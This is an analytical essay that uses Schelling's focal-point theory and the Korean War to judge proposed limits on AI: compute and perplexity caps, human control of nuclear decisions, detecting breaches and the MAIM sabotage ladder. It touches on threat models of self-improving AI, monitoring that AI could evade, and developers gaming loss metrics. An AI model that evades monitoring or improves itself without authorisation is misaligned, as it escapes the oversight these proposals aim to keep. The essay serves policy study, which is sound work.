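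The Yalu appears twice in the table with different results. The river was the same in both cases, but the two governments expected different consequences from crossing it.

What happened at the waist of Korea is even harder to explain by geography. Schelling thought the waist would have made a good stopping place, because it gave the shortest defensive line and an army could halt there without seeming to intend to go further. MacArthur had planned to seal off the peninsula along the road from Pyongyang to Wonsan. On 17 October he dropped that plan and set a new line 80 to 130 miles further north, according to Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*. The waist was easy to defend and recognise, but he expected to win the war by going past it.

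Terrain did matter to the armies once they had dug in. From late 1951 so many soldiers died for each hill that neither side could advance far, and this would have been so even if the two governments had shared no expectations, so the front is poor evidence for Schelling's argument. He was right that geography helped limit the air war, since a pilot can see a river more easily than a parallel, but it helped only people who already had a reason to stop.

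### Ten cents in the laboratory

Economists have tested focal points under much better control than a war allows. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) reports experiments in which pairs of people chose between two options, labelled X and Y, without talking, and earned money only if their choices matched. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reviews the results. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time.

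The experimenters then made one player's payment slightly larger. If both chose X, one player got $5.10 and the other $5, and if both chose Y, the amounts were reversed. Now only 52 per cent chose X, and the expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent they would have achieved by tossing coins. When the larger payment was $6 or $10, the expected rate of matching was 46 or 47 per cent.

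When the payoffs differed by ten cents, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did. With larger differences, most people chose whichever option paid them more. Both patterns led to mismatches.

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) got better results with a design closer to a territorial dispute. Two players each had a base on a grid of squares, which also held two discs worth money. Each player secretly claimed discs, and if both claimed the same one, neither got anything. In some games each disc lay near one player's base, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. In others the positions didn't suggest who should take which disc. The table shows how much of the available money the players could expect to earn.

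| Value of the two discs | With a nearer disc for each player | With no such hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 points |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 points |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 points |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 points |

The hint helped a great deal when the players had no reason to disagree. It still helped when one disc was worth slightly more, but at 10 to 1 any remaining effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A later experiment tested unequal payments separately from opposed preferences. People coordinated fairly well on an unequal result if both wanted the same one, so the main obstacle is that each prefers a different result.

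Governments also rarely know how much a line is worth to the other side. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, told players only their own payments, so they could not be sure whether their interests conflicted. The hint had only a small effect, even though this uncertainty might have made it more useful.

In the experiments, a difference of ten cents can spoil a focal point, yet the Yalu held when MacArthur saw much to gain by bombing across it. The experiments lacked two things that mattered in Korea. Players who failed to agree lost only a few dollars, whereas governments feared a much larger war. Most players also had no shared history, while American bombers had been stopping at the Yalu for months before China openly entered the war. The experiments are better evidence of how hard it is to find a line when interests conflict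 than of how long people will keep to one they already have.

Communication changes the results. In one experiment that Isoni and colleagues describe, two players had to settle on one of two outcomes, each favouring a different player. Without communication, they reached a particular player's favourite 19 per cent of the time. When that player could send a non-binding message saying what he would do, they reached it 96 per cent of the time. Zhou's warning was much less effective. The player who received the message could earn something only by going along with it, but Washington thought it could ignore Zhou and still win.

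Another experiment let both players see each other's claims and revise their own for 90 seconds. The players tried first to leave no money unclaimed and then to divide it evenly. The discs' positions mattered mainly in deciding who got the larger share when an even split was impossible. The truce talks were far more complicated, but there too the obvious line mattered less once the two sides could compare maps.

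### Old boundaries and small advances

Outside the laboratory, many arbitrary lines have lasted. In *The Making of the Territorial Order*, Carter and Goemans (2011) collected data on the new international borders created by secession, partition and force in the twentieth century. They find that governments usually drew these borders along earlier administrative boundaries, rather than along lines that were easier to defend or that matched where national groups lived. Borders drawn this way led to fewer disputes later. They argue that an old boundary gives negotiators a ready answer in the short term and helps people on both sides coordinate in the long term.

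This is good evidence that terrain matters less than one might expect. It is weaker evidence for focal points, because an old provincial boundary comes with tax offices, land records and police districts, which are useful in themselves. Most of these borders also marked a settlement, rather than limits that armies had to observe during a war.

Korea fits the pattern only in part. The parallel that the colonels chose in 1945 cut across the old provincial boundaries. By 1950 it had separated two governments for several years, which may be why diplomats kept coming back to it. But the border that has lasted since 1953 follows a battlefront.

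The political scientist Dan Altman argues that a red line is vulnerable to small advances if it is arbitrary or imprecise. An opponent who goes slightly past an arbitrary line takes so little that fighting over it seems absurd, and an opponent who exploits an imprecise line can deny having crossed it. Schelling objected to limited numbers of nuclear bombs for a similar reason.

Altman writes about rival governments, but MacArthur treated his own government's limits in much the same way. In September 1950 the Joint Chiefs told him that "as a matter of policy" only South Korean troops should operate near the Chinese and Soviet borders. He first kept other troops south of a line through four towns. On 17 October he moved that line to within 40 miles of Manchuria, and a week later he removed it. When the Joint Chiefs asked why, he answered that they had stated a policy but had not forbidden anything.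 He also said the matter had been covered at his meeting with Truman on Wake Island, though nobody else there recorded any discussion of it. The Joint Chiefs let his order stand.

It was much harder for him to argue this way about the ban on bombing Manchuria, because he could not claim that the Chinese bank of the Yalu was in Korea.

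## Could two rivals come to recognise an arbitrary limit on AI?

MacArthur could not plausibly claim that the Chinese bank of the Yalu was in Korea, but an AI developer could argue about nearly any limit. AI systems advance gradually on many scales, including the computing power used to train them and the length of the tasks they can finish alone. None of these scales has a break that rival governments would both pick out.

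Rivals can come to recognise an arbitrary limit. Two colonels chose the 38th parallel in half an hour, and a few years later diplomats kept coming back to it as a place to stop the war. On Schelling's account, rivals are more likely to recognise a limit if it is the only one of its kind, if people can state it in a few words, if they have kept to it before, and if it forbids a whole kind of act instead of an amount. One can judge three different limits on AI by these criteria: a cap on the computing used in training, a cap on how well a model predicts text, and a rule that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

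### A cap on computing

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. They usually estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) and then by six. A model with 17 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. Nothing special happens at that figure, and training on a tenth more text, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, would probably make the model very slightly better.

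Legislators have picked compute thresholds anyway. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published a draft treaty with much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

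| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, lower threshold | 10^22 | The developer needs approval, and the coalition monitors the training |
| Draft treaty, upper threshold | 10^24 | The treaty prohibits the training |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The developer must notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce the risks |
| California's act | 10^26 | The developer must publish information about the model, and the largest companies must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks |

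Every threshold in the table is a power of ten, so the people who wrote these rules favoured round numbers, as Schelling's respondents did. But four different powers of ten are already in use. If an American official and a Chinese official each had to write down a limit on training compute without consulting the other, both might choose a round number and still end up a hundredfold apart, much like the people who chose "a crossroads" on a map that had many.

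The figures already in law, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, might have an advantage. Carter and Goemans found that governments drawing a new border usually reuse an old administrative one, and these figures are the nearest thing AI has to old provincial boundaries. However, passing them only triggers legal duties, and developers don't have to stop there. A company that passes 10^25 in Europe takes on some duties and keeps training. In Korea, both sides came to expect American bombers to turn back at the Yalu because they did so month after month. By contrast, people see AI models pass the legal thresholds, so they come to expect that later ones will too. Still, these laws create a habit of counting training in FLOP and reporting the count to a government, which would help anyone who later negotiated a real cap.

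Scher and colleagues don't claim that the limit in their draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, is a natural stopping place. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that they chose a low figure because setting it too high could be disastrous. Some well-known models were already above it. They estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for the American model gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI.

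A numerical cap near the level of existing models has some meaning, because it amounts to "stop about where we are". The negotiators in Korea chose the line of contact between the armies for a similar reason. But the front had hardly moved for months when they chose it, whereas AI developers are still advancing.

### When the same number means more

Better algorithms let a developer get more ability out of the same amount of computing. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computing needed for a given level of ability every year. After two years, a training run capped at 10^24 FLOP would reach the ability that takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP today, which is the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-R1. After five years, it would reach what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today. The cap would no longer restrain what it was meant to restrain, even though developers had kept to it the whole time.

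The parties could lower the cap each year to make up for this. At the same rate, it would fall to 5 × 10^23, then 2.5 × 10^23, then 1.25 × 10^23. These numbers are not round, and every revision gives each party a chance to ask for a different one. A negotiator who defends 10^24 by asking "If not here, where?" has a much weaker case once the parties have moved the line twice.

Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds and would also restrict research into better algorithms. Restricting research deals with the problem directly, but it makes the treaty much less simple. Anyone can compare a reported figure with 10^24, but inspectors would need judgment to decide whether a particular piece of mathematics counts as research towards superhuman AI, and two governments could judge the same paper differently.

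Developers can also add ability after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that models would gain ability through more pretraining, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. California's act also counts the computing used in later rounds of training, but not the computing a model uses while it works out an answer.

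A compute cap is also a limit on an amount, the kind of limit Schelling thought weakest between enemies. That weakness matters less when the parties can talk, as the governments that paid for UNRRA did. Two governments could certainly write a cap of 10^24 into a treaty, but they would be very unlikely to arrive at it by watching each other's models, because they couldn't tell from a finished model how much computing went into it.

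### A cap on how well a model predicts text

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use a different scale, perplexity, as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before later training teaches it to write code or help a user.

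To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the evaluator records the probability p it gave to the token that came next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is the log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, and a lower score is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2, because it is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

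overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures from Pachocki's essay. The last two columns below convert them, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
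| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | About 2.0 | About 50% |

If the assumption is right, the range that Pachocki singled out contains a perplexity of exactly 2. That is relevant to Schelling's argument, because 2 is a much more obvious place to stop than 2.1 or 1.9. But the figure applies only to OpenAI's test, which uses text from the company's own code, and a model that scores 2 on that code might score 5 on newspapers. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units, so one can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves. If both companies promised to stop at 2, they would be agreeing to different limits.

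A common test would solve this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say they think a reasonable third party could produce one fairly easily. The companies would have to agree on the test text before a perplexity score would be meaningful, so this limit too would have to be negotiated.

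In the passage that Larsen and colleagues quote, Pachocki proposed temporary "common limits" that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a similar but broader proposal. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the companies would agree on how capable AI may become and require safeguards before each step up.

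A limit on perplexity would catch an improvement that a limit on compute would miss, because a better pretraining algorithm lets a developer reach a lower perplexity with the same amount of compute. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, who was speaking personally and thought perplexity a better guide than compute because so much recent progress has come from using computing more efficiently.

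Scores on this scale are also falling fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a developer more than three years at the old rate but only five to six months at the new one. A limit can gain authority from precedent only if somebody stops at it, and at this speed developers could pass the most promising number before anyone agrees to stop there.

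### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, a cap on loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Kaplan compared OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal ability index. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

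OpenAI's own graph supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from work done after pretraining, so a cap set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed that progress.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If the figure also applied to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it does, and the true effect could well be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more work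 into everything else.

That shift is also one of Kaplan's objections. As 凤凰网 reports, he thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to produce unintended behaviour, and Anthropic has evidence that faulty training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that pushed companies towards this method could make AI more dangerous.

His remaining objection is that developers could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model any less capable. Larsen and colleagues give the example of an excellent model trained never to use the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln p has no upper bound as p approaches zero, its perplexity would be infinite, the worst possible score. An auditor would notice that at once, but other cases are harder. A developer might have good reasons to divide text into tokens in a new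 way, or to train a model to predict several tokens at a time, even if the change also happened to make the score worse. Commanders in Korea similarly stretched the meaning of "military target".

Larsen and colleagues also worry that unused progress would accumulate under a cap. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods, and a company that broke the limit, or stole those methods, could then leap ahead. In the earlier calculation, the gain from crossing the river stayed at 2. Here, the gain from breaking the limit might rise to 3 and then 4 while everybody kept it. For a cap on AI to hold, its authority would have to grow at least as fast as the temptation to break it.

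They still support the proposal because they think amending a flawed first standard would be easier than having none. That is reasonable for companies that can meet and revise a text, but it would not work for rivals who are trying to infer a rule from each other's behaviour, because an amendment looks like a breach to anyone who has not heard about it.

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure among several. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions are closer to what people fear, but they replace one number with four, each needing its own test and threshold. Loss alone would therefore make a good focal point and the four together a poor one, even though loss misses much of the danger.

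The exchange did include one small act of reciprocity. Companies rarely publish their loss, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" to OpenAI's disclosure. Schelling's neighbours do something similar when one stops hammering at ten and the other turns the radio down. But both companies are American, and their scientists can read each other's essays. They also exchanged only information, and neither stopped training at a particular score because the other had.

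### People decide on nuclear weapons

The third candidate, a rule that humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons, does not depend on measuring ability. When Joe Biden met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Lima on 16 November 2024, both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in a joint paper for a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

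The 2024 version of the rule is close to what Schelling recommended. It is all-or-none, because it forbids giving AI any part of the decision to use nuclear weapons rather than setting a permitted share. It is easy to state. It also follows existing precedent, since people have made every decision so far to use or withhold nuclear weapons. If an American and a Chinese official each had to write down a limit on AI in nuclear forces without consulting the other, both might well choose this one.

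Donald Trump and Xi Jinping extended the idea in November 2026. After they met in Shenzhen, the American government announced that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work. Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the time, so the two governments could affirm a common rule without being on good terms.

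Because Trump and Biden belong to opposing parties, a rule that has survived the change of government looks less like one president's preference. Xi now has some reason to expect the next president to repeat it.

But the two presidents' wider version loses some of the clarity that made the nuclear rule promising. A nuclear weapon is easy to tell from any other weapon, while people can disagree about which military decisions are "major". Washington's secret order of April 1951 had the same weakness, because it depended on whether an air attack was "major".

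Even the nuclear rule has a borderline case. Suppose a warning system reports an attack, a program recommends a response, and a president has four minutes to approve it. A person has formally decided, but may have had no real chance to refuse. Two governments could both keep the rule as they understood it while relying on machines to very different degrees.

The rule has also required its supporters to give up little so far. No government is known to want a machine to choose when to start a nuclear war, so the fact that governments have kept the promise does not show that they would keep it if strongly tempted to break it. The same doubt applies to the limit on poison gas, if commanders had little use for it. A military might be tempted to break the promise if it believed that waiting for a human to decide would lose it the war.

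The rule also limits only one use of AI, so both governments could follow it fully while their companies trained systems of any ability.

| | Cap on training compute | Cap on perplexity | Human decision on nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the only one of its kind? | No, laws and proposals use at least four powers of ten | No, the number depends on the test text | Nearly, since few other rules would be as obvious |
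| Is it simple? | Yes to state, no to adjust | No, outsiders need the test and an auditor | Yes, until someone asks what counts as deciding |
| Is there a precedent? | Developers have passed lower numbers and kept going | None before November 2026 | People have made every such decision so far |
| Is it all-or-none? | No | No | Yes for nuclear weapons, no for "major" military decisions |
| What does it restrain? | The size of training runs | Progress in pretraining | One use of AI, and not its ability |

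### Does an arbitrary threshold suffice?

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable prohibitions against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. The call did not specify the prohibitions, but its organisers suggested examples elsewhere, such as a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. They also suggested keeping nuclear launches under human control.

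A critic of the call argued online that hardly any of its proposals were red lines, because a red line should have a clear trigger, after which governments take drastic action. Models were getting steadily better at tests of self-copying, the critic said, and no score stood out as the place to stop. By some readings, AI had already crossed the proposed lines on mass surveillance and on help with weapons of mass destruction. The critic also made up some deliberately bad red lines, including one against AI that uses scarce water, and complained that nothing in the call would rule them out. The call's signatories might later find that they had agreed to quite different things.

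One of the organisers replied that an arbitrary threshold is good enough. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations accept some small chance of catastrophe, such as one in 10,000 a year, and adding or removing a zero would not matter much. The important thing is to have a threshold beyond which everyone has to take precautions. Without one, people might get used to each small advance until it was too late. The organiser wanted a technical body to work out the details after a treaty and update them as the science improved.

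Aviation shows that an arbitrary limit can work when a regulator sets and enforces it. Regulators usually ask manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nothing in physics makes a billion the right figure, but manufacturers don't have to guess it, because the regulator publishes it and can refuse to certify the aircraft. Rival manufacturers answer to the same regulator, while the United States and China have no authority above them to set a limit on AI.

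The organiser is right about limits that somebody can announce and enforce, but the critic is right when two parties have to find a limit for themselves. Schelling held both views. He thought armies needed a landmark such as a river to mark a limit only when they had no negotiators to agree on one.

A treaty would settle where the limit is, but it would not fully solve the problem of getting governments to keep to it. Each government would still ask whether the other expected it to stop at the agreed number, and what it could get away with just beyond that. The critic's objection applies again here, because a government that had never believed in the number would find it easy to excuse exceeding it slightly.

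The organiser also offered a more precise line, from OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI would halt further development if AI could produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months, unless the company had specified adequate safeguards. A rival could still ask why it should be a fifth and not a quarter, and people could disagree about what counts as a generation.

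### What 25 AI researchers thought

The people who build AI are divided about red lines too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to discuss the possibility that AI will take over AI research, and interviewed the 25 who accepted. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

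Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were split over whether it was a good idea to set red lines, which Field and colleagues defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Almost all favoured measures to make AI research more transparent, and five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it.

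Even supporters found the line hard to specify. One participant, a forecaster, said that the more concrete a red line is, the "more decoupled" it becomes from the danger it is meant to represent. A test score is concrete, but AI could exceed it and still be safe, or become dangerous before reaching it. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger much better, but nobody can say exactly when it begins. One participant noted that even the software that translates programs into machine instructions includes some intelligence and can help improve AI.

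The same conflict arises between Pachocki's single number and Kaplan's four measures. In Korea the two requirements happened to coincide fairly well, because a raid on Manchuria was both easy to define and dangerous.

A former employee of a leading company called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Schelling would probably have agreed, since a rule that needs no interpretation leaves a commander less room to argue. But another person said that any threshold set now might look silly in hindsight, and that a ban could stop useful work for no reason. A third pointed out that a red line can do harm if it comes too early and is useless if it comes too late.

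The study is a useful guide to the arguments, but not to how common each view is among AI researchers. The sample is small, 157 invitees did not take part, and ten of the participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The study's lead author devised the categories alone and used Anthropic's model Claude to help sort the answers.

The paper's most relevant finding for rival powers comes from one participant, a Chinese professor, who said that people in China mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications. Participants also described Silicon Valley's outlook as very different from that of Germany and Britain. These are impressions from 2025 and may no longer hold. But just as Schelling's New Haven respondents thought of Grand Central Station because of where they lived, "no self-improving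 AI" may stand out as a limit in San Francisco but not in Beijing.

### What repetition would have to look like

A tradition of not using nuclear weapons developed because governments that had them fought wars without using them. For a similar tradition to develop around a limit on AI, a developer would have to reach the limit and visibly wait there while able to go further. A rival would then have to do the same when it reached the limit. A cap far above anything developers can build doesn't create a record of restraint, because nobody has to hold back to keep it.

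Pachocki's temporary limits would at least create these occasions. If developers stopped at one perplexity score until they could monitor their models well enough, and then stopped again at a lower one, people might come to expect the pauses even though the scores kept changing. The convention would then be to wait, rather than to stop at any particular score. Drivers similarly expect one another to stop at a red light, although no light stays red.

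A traffic light, however, changes for everyone at once, and no driver controls it. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki named nobody to judge whether developers had kept to the limits. If each company or government decided for itself that it understood its models well enough to continue, its rival could not tell an honest judgment from an excuse. After two or three convenient judgments, both would expect every limit to be dropped when the next model was ready.

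Precedent for the human-decision rule can build up with much less effort, because each year in which no machine launches a nuclear weapon adds to the record without either government giving anything up. For the same reason, those years will provide little evidence of whether the rule would hold once a commander believed that a machine could decide faster and better.

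## Would a breach of an AI limit be seen and answered?

Rivals who settled on a limit for AI would have fewer of the advantages that the United States and China had in the Korean War. If American bombers had attacked an airfield in Manchuria, people there would have known at once, and Beijing within hours. By the end of the war, China could probably have raided the airfields around Seoul in reply. The American attack might have helped UN troops, but it would not have given the United States lasting power over China. A few people in Washington could forbid such attacks, and when pilots strayed over the border, both governments had days to work out what had happened.

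### Seeing the breach

Bombs leave craters, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running models for customers. Satellites can find the building and roughly indicate its power supply, but they can't show what its chips are calculating.

How easily a developer could hide a breach depends on the limit. Take the cap of 10^24 FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many companies have used for training, manages very roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A thousand of them would reach the cap in

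10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

Those chips would fit in a warehouse and draw one or two megawatts. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips and a hundred times the power, which is much harder to hide. A stricter cap on computing is therefore easier to break in secret.

Inspectors could track the chips instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) point out that few companies can make the most advanced chips and that large data centres hold most of them. They want governments to track shipments and to have chips report their location. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it obeyed the limit, without revealing the owner's secrets. They call this speculative, and both governments would have to trust the AI inspector, whoever built it.

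A limit on what AI can do is harder to monitor than a limit on computing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software. A foreign intelligence service would have to detect from a distance an ability that the developer itself might not know about.

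Washington could safely ignore the Soviet pilots in Korea because they did not threaten to change the balance of power. A government that discovered a secret project to build superhuman AI would have much less reason to keep quiet.

### Answering in kind

Schelling asked whether the other side could answer a breach of any given limit with an equivalent step. A limit on AI seems to pass this test easily. If a Chinese company trained a model beyond an agreed cap, American companies could do the same, and would probably do so readily.

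However, training a second oversized model in reply does little harm to the side that broke the limit. A raid on Andong would have destroyed Chinese aircraft and killed Chinese people, whereas a second model destroys nothing, and the side that started first may stay ahead. If the two governments had set the cap because they feared losing control of AI, the reply would also increase the danger to everyone, including the side that replied.

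A reply can still deter without hurting anyone. A government breaks a cap to get ahead, so it can't expect to gain much if it expects its rival to resume training immediately. The threat to resume would restrain China more than the United States, because China is behind and would have more to fear from a new race. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best Chinese model that anyone can download only about three months behind the best public American ones.

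Washington could also respond to a breach by cutting off China's supply of chips, but it has already carried out much of that threat. In the week when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again and extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A penalty already in place can't deter a breach, although an offer to lift it might reward restraint.

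### How much there is to gain

In the earlier calculation, bombing across a river brought a gain of 2 and risked a loss of 10. The gain from breaking a limit on AI could look far larger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If the gain were 12 and the loss still 10, breaking the limit would be worthwhile even if a wider conflict were certain.

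But superintelligence is worth having only if its owner can control it. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it controls at 100 and one it doesn't control at −100. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the project is worth nothing, and even a small risk of retaliation is enough to deter it. If it puts the chance of control at 60 per cent, the project is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, and a loss of 10 from retaliation would not deter it. The limit would therefore be least likely to deter the government most confident that it could control AI, even if that confidence was unjustified.

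This also assumes the government can keep things as they are by holding back. If it believes its rival is about to break the limit anyway, holding back means coming second. Truman never faced that choice at the Yalu, because China could not have won the war by bombing Pusan first.

### Who decides, and how quickly

In November 1950 a few telephone calls stopped the attack on the Yalu bridges, but no president decides when an American AI company starts training a model. MIRI suggests that governments may let companies race ahead because they fear that any interference would make them lose the lead.

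Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and a government could make each of them ask permission before starting one. It would then have fewer people to supervise than Truman did, since any of hundreds of pilots could have strayed over the border.

Some mistakes would also be easier to repair than those in Korea. The United States could not undo the strafing of a Soviet airfield, but a company that accidentally trained a model past a cap could delete it while inspectors watched, provided nobody had copied it.

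Rivals would have much less time to respond to a breach if the limit lay close to the danger. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. He thinks this would probably take months to produce a superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. MIRI answers that it might go too fast for that, and that a government that waited until such systems were at work would have almost no margin for error. A limit on building data centres would give more warning, because construction takes months before training can start.

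### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a harsher response than resuming one's own training. A government that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first.

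"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the leading AI powers. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other countries' survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those countries would sabotage the project before it was finished. Since sabotage is fairly easy, anyone planning such a project should expect it to fail. According to the paper, no treaty is needed as long as governments recognise this situation.

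By contrast, they expect a voluntary pause to break down. Militaries want the abilities that a pause would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work.

Their example of how retaliation might escalate has five steps. The last column of the table adds what the target would probably notice.

| Step | Examples | Would the target notice? |
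|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, getting into their phones | Probably not |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often | It might blame an ordinary fault |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, deleting code | Yes, but perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Missiles fired at a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
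| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

To keep this from escalating, they want each side to know the steps beforehand and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. They doubt that a country could protect a project by putting it underground, because construction could take three to five times as long and a rival could sabotage the site in the meantime.

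Schelling would have recognised some of these steps as good stopping places, since a missile strike is a different kind of attack from a computer virus. MAIM is much less clear about what would trigger the retaliation.

MIRI's main criticism is that AI speeds up AI research a little more with each new model, so a developer can approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. A company doesn't even have to aim at automated research to get there, because a model better at programming in general will also be better at programming AI. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular. Governments are supposed to win the right to inspect by threatening sabotage, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

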